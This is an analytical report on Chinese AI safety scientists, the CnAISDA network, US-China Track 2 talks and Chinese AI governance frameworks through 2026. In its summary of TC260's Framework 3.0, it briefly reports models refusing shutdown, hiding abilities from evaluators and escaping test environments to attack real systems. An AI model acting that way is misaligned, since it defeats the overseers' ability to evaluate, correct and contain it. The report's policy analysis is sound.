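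So they agreed that openness helps outsiders to find flaws, but disagreed about how much that helps. The comparison with ordinary open-source software is misleading here. When someone finds a hole in an open-source web browser, the developers publish a repair and users install it to stay safe. If someone finds that an open-weight model can help to design a pathogen, the developers can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Fu's argument therefore works well for flaws that hurt the user, but poorly for abilities that the user wants and that endanger others. Published weights also reveal less than source code does, because researchers can test and alter the model but often can't see its training data.

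Fu's argument is in some tension with statements she has signed. She signed the Venice statement five months before Paris and the Shanghai statement five months after. Both call for monitoring after release, which is unreliable for models that people can download. Perhaps she reads those demands as applying only to models that a company runs itself, or thinks the benefits of openness justify an exception.

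The London statement of April 2026, which Yao and Zhang signed, is closer to Bengio's position. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, the signatories describe the safeguards on open-weight models as fragile and "routinely bypassed". But they also want developers to publish open-source versions of their tools for filtering dangerous data, which partly fits Fu's view. Early access for official evaluators would also partly address her complaint about secretive companies. Fu's signature is unconfirmed, so we can't tell from the statement whether she has changed her mind.

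Some of her colleagues have moved towards a middle position. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, calls the argument over open and closed models oversimplified in a chapter of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, the centre's March 2026 report on misuse of AI by non-state actors. She would let developers release general reasoning and coding abilities openly, but restrict models proven able to deceive people in advanced ways or to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Companies would test how an untrained person might misuse a model before publishing its weights, and they might wait until safety research had matured. In the same report, Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, wants developers of open models to remain responsible for them after release. These proposals are compatible with London and much more cautious than Fu was in Paris. By mid-2026, according to DigiChina, media reports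 suggested that some restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models might follow.

### Where their names part

Outside IDAIS, the most substantial text that Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote is "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", a *Science* article of May 2024. Bengio led its 25 authors, who also include Russell and the Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They repeat the Oxford call for a third of AI research budgets, addressing it to large technology companies and public funders. They want governments to protect whistleblowers and to require developers to report incidents and show that their plans keep risk acceptably low. For exceptionally dangerous future systems, they say governments should be ready to license development, limit how much the systems may do on their own, and halt work if worrying abilities appear. The Venice signatories asked for something similar four months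 later.

Fu is not among the authors. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* display several dozen of its more than 300 signatories, including Yao, Zhang and Xue but not Fu. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but governments look almost certain to miss that deadline. The organisers leave the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so signatories endorse the idea of prohibitions but commit to very little about what should be prohibited.

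Fu's absence is not evidence of dissent, since she had already signed much more specific red lines in Beijing in 2024. A signature may be missing because someone was not invited or overlooked an e-mail. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, is an even clearer example of why a missing signature need not mean disagreement. Its signatories say that AI could make biological attacks easier to carry out and more destructive, with the worst case possibly feasible within a few years. Yao is the only one of the four who signed it, but Zhang signed the London statement, which makes the same two points about biology, and Fu's centre discusses biological risks with American experts.

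Zhang and Xue co-authored the first Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in April 2025. It lists research problems and requires little of governments, which makes it easier for scientists from rival countries to sign. A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which takes account of more capable AI agents and growing misuse. Zhang was also a senior adviser to the 2025 edition of Bengio's safety report, according to Singer and colleagues. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four contributed to the 2026 edition of either document.

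Their position on the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing such systems for now, is also unconfirmed. A signature would be informative, because a prohibition goes well beyond testing and thresholds. The letter can at least be discussed in China. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries an interview about it, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which a *People's Daily* commentator questions Zeng Yi.

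### The talks with Brookings

Fu's centre, CISS, has pursued the cooperation she argues for through private meetings. It held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, between October 2019 and June 2026, Xiao and colleagues report. The Chinese contributors to their volume come from the CISS project team, which includes Xiao, Sun and Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. Sun sees a role for think tanks, scholars and retired military officers in such talks.

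In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) says that Chinese and American experts in Track 2 talks have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and ways to build confidence between the two sides. When CISS and Brookings met in Munich in February 2026, misuse by non-state actors was one of the main topics, two months before the London signatories took it up.

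Each side has published its own project reports, along with three reports on terminology. The meetings have run for more than six years, and agreeing on definitions has been a necessary part of them because words such as *anquan* are ambiguous. The June 2026 volume contains only the Chinese team's essays, so it is evidence of what that team took from the talks, not of what Brookings accepted.

Xiao makes an argument there that Fu only hints at. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an AI agent disabled part of a power grid during a crisis, for example, the government that suffered the damage might retaliate against a rival that had nothing to do with it. Xiao therefore wants better channels for communicating about major AI incidents and joint discussions of how to test models. The notification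 system the two governments discussed in September would serve the same purpose, but there is no evidence that the idea came from these talks.

In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, Sun welcomes the November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons, and wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. But he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He wants experts to examine each step in the use of nuclear weapons, from deployment to the decision to fire, and identify where AI adds a specific risk. China and the United States could then look for limits that both would accept.

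## Have they changed what China does?

Inside China, the clearest result of their work is CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Yao, Xue and Fu helped to build it, but Zhang has no documented role in it. It is much harder to tell whether any of the four has changed the rules that Chinese AI developers have to follow.

### A network with a Tsinghua address

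Some Chinese experts began to want a counterpart to the British and American institutes when those appeared in late 2023, according to Singer and colleagues. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward, and some set up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Forming a network spared the government from choosing between them.

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. I-AIIG lists eight founding members: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under the industry ministry. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and drafts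 standards. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development interests.

CnAISDA lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. In Paris, Xue introduced the network as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Yao gave a keynote on the growth of technical safety teams in China, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that runs safety forums and works with some of the network's members, so its account is not fully independent. Fu promoted CnAISDA at another Paris event and in a newspaper article, although the network's website did not mention her in 2025.

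Some sources misdate the network's founding. MIRI puts it in June 2025, when the Carnegie study of the network came out, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) had already appeared on 6 February, a few days before the summit.

The network presented six proposals in Paris:

- a global system of governance with the UN at its centre, in which safety institutes share what they learn and countries are able to curb dangerous models
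- cooperation against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals
- scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early warning of systems that might cause a catastrophe
- shared information on safety standards, regulation and research
- joint research on safeguards, and expert panels to assess risks
- help for developing countries in building their own capacity to govern AI

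The proposal on red lines is the closest to the IDAIS statements. The English version includes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Yao, Xue and Fu had signed a demand for such thresholds in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese version includes early warning about these systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which makes it a weaker demand.

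### What CnAISDA does

Britain created its institute as a new government body to test models, with £50 million a year and, by 2025, more than 100 staff. In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own. This was still true in the autumn, when the Carnegie authors called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

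Some of its members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an assessment of 18 leading models, covering risks such as self-replication, strategic deception and help with biological weapons. The assessment used evaluation software from the British institute. Yao's group has also moved into this work, and at CnAISDA's closed-door meeting in July 2026 he presented Tsinghua's safety benchmarks and its research on automating the evaluation of frontier models.

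These testers seem to lack power over developers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of conference reports by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Britain's institute avoids that conflict, though its budget alone would not give it legal power over a company either.

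Since mid-2025 CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it organised the World AI Conference's first plenary session devoted to safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's main economic planning agency, said there that several institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, no official had publicly confirmed the government's support before. Fu had made the same claim in Paris, but she no longer held a government post.

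CAICT also released a revised version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 at the session. The new text has more on misuse in high-risk fields and includes a promise to take part in international dialogue. It drops the original's references to AI agents and robots, and does not specify which frontier risks companies should prevent. Concordia AI counts five new companies alongside the original 17, but according to the AI Frontiers article, DeepSeek, one of the 17, was absent from the second round. Companies face no penalty under either version for breaking their promises. None of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled it by the autumn of 2025.

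More than 70 people attended the July 2026 meeting, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards. This is useful work for a network whose main purpose is to talk to foreigners, but it gives the network no say over what Chinese companies release.

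### What China's leaders have said

The case that the four have influenced policy depends mainly on three statements from the top of the Chinese system.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set economic and social policy for the next five years at its Third Plenum. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", among measures on public safety problems such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official then wrote in the *People's Daily* in favour of research on "frontier safety technology", so at least one official took the goal to cover advanced models. Singer and colleagues credit Yao, Xue and Fu with much else but do not connect them with this decision. The only sign of a link is that IDAIS scientists had presented their Beijing statement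 to senior officials four months earlier.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the need for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues write that a recent speech by Xi Jinping suggests the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking, but they describe no meeting or memo through which this might have happened.

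The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, not one of the four. Three months later, in a speech in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI notes that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before. Outsiders don't know whether he told the Politburo the same thing, or got the idea from colleagues at Tsinghua. Still, his briefing means that the leadership has sources of advice on the subject besides these four.

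Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026. MIRI quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of this was already in the Politburo summary of 15 months earlier, but the mention of loss of control was new. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it his first known mention of that risk in AI specifically. He had raised it in January about future technologies in general.

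The DigiChina contributors offer several explanations, none of which credits the four. Arcesati doubts that Xi necessarily meant what Western safety researchers mean by "control", which in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks the reason is that Chinese models have nearly caught up. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. Lu adds that officials now also have a reason to show that they share the worries of foreign audiences, such as the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Yao, Zhang and Xue are among those signatories, but in Lu's account the signatories are people Beijing wants to reassure rather than people who advise it.

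Timing is poor evidence of their influence in all three cases. The four have given or signed so many warnings since 2023 that almost any speech by a Chinese leader would have come within a few months of one.

There is better evidence that they have access to senior officials. In July 2025 Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and another American technology executive in a meeting with Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. According to the official account, the visitors said that progress "must be balanced with safety". Few scientists can say that directly to someone so senior. But the account does not mention which risks they discussed, and Chen's reported reply, that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety, repeated standard policy.

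### What the rules require

China regulates AI heavily, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that political content has been the main driver of its binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns. A 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to carry out safety evaluations, but these focus on preventing politically sensitive output, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

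This had changed little by July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended that month's conference, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. Companies treated it as compliance, and their laboratories gave little priority to loss of control. Nobody else can check these private conversations, but his account matches the published rules.

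The new rules and guidelines of 2025 add less than one would expect from their number. A revision of the cybersecurity law added provisions on AI but, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, created no new binding obligations for developers. In September 2025 TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term.

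The strongest evidence of a change in official thinking is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every September since 2024. The 2025 version covers the risk of AI helping people develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

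TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. One of its five principles is about preventing loss of control, and it calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic risk. Much of this is similar to what IDAIS statements say.

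Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 version was mainly for a domestic audience, though foreign readers might suspect that such language is only for them. Officials released it during China's annual cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later, and the original 2024 version had already led to technical standards inside China. The 2026 version came out at the same domestic event.

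The four's part in the framework is uncertain. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies attached to the internet regulator among the drafters, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. The framework's principles include "agile governance", Xue's term for his own approach, but many policy scholars use it. Firmer evidence comes from a commentary on the framework's first version, released in 2024, which researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, published in an official cybersecurity journal. The commentary quoted the Venice meeting of IDAIS, so people who explain policy to other Chinese officials and experts had read what the scientists said there. But they were commenting on a finished document, which TC260 had released in the same month as the Venice meeting.

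The framework is also not binding, and its drafters call the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". No known Chinese rule requires developers to test models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. That may change, since China tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after the first framework, and in 2025 it took only ten days to invite organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. By October 2026 experts had drafted AI laws, and the government had introduced export controls on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* predicts that these controls will not end open-weight releases. Export controls limit who can have a technology, so they are weak evidence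 that the government is concerned about its safety.

Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. That fits a network with official approval and no budget, but it does not explain the framework, which has domestic readers and becomes more specific each year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is blunter, saying that many academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policy. The evidence fits a position between these two views. Officials have taken up the worry about loss of control, and the four are among several people who may have brought it to them. But that worry has not yet stopped any Chinese developer from going ahead with a release.

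### Partners abroad

If the government wants CnAISDA mainly as a way into global talks, the network's value at home depends partly on who will talk to it. The international group of safety institutes left China out when it formed. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA appeared, the US vice president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Some American officials fear that technical cooperation on safety would improve China's military or hacking abilities, and members of Congress proposed restricting joint research.

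In March 2025 the US government added BAAI, a founding member of CnAISDA, to its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. They may still talk to it, but it is unclear when a technical conversation about AI counts as a transfer, so a cautious American laboratory will probably stay away.

Washington has since become more willing to talk. Xiao points out that the government dialogue Xi and President Trump agreed on in May 2026 follows a two-year gap in official talks on AI. Now that the two governments can deal with each other directly, CnAISDA could become either more useful as a source of experts or easier to ignore.

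China was also missing from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026. The signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Both promises resemble proposals that CnAISDA made in Paris 21 months earlier. The United States did not sign either, so China's absence does not suggest that it was unusually isolated.

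Other governments have been easier to reach. Britain held an AI dialogue with China in May 2026, although it is unclear whether CnAISDA was involved. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

China has meanwhile built a much larger forum of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there. China's foreign minister signed for China, and the UN secretary-general attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy.

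WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but its early programme is mostly about spreading the technology. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Critics see WAICO as an attempt to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN can agree on anything. Others think it could complement a proposed UN fund with the same purposes. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, but that the others are right about what the organisation will do.

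Of the six proposals that CnAISDA took to Paris, WAICO so far best matches the one on helping developing countries. Xue has argued for such help. The proposals on red lines and dangerous models have no comparable organisation behind them. TC260's 2026 framework names WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety. If it is used that way, discussions of loss of control could move to a body where governments make the decisions and where the countries that build most of the frontier models outside China are not members.
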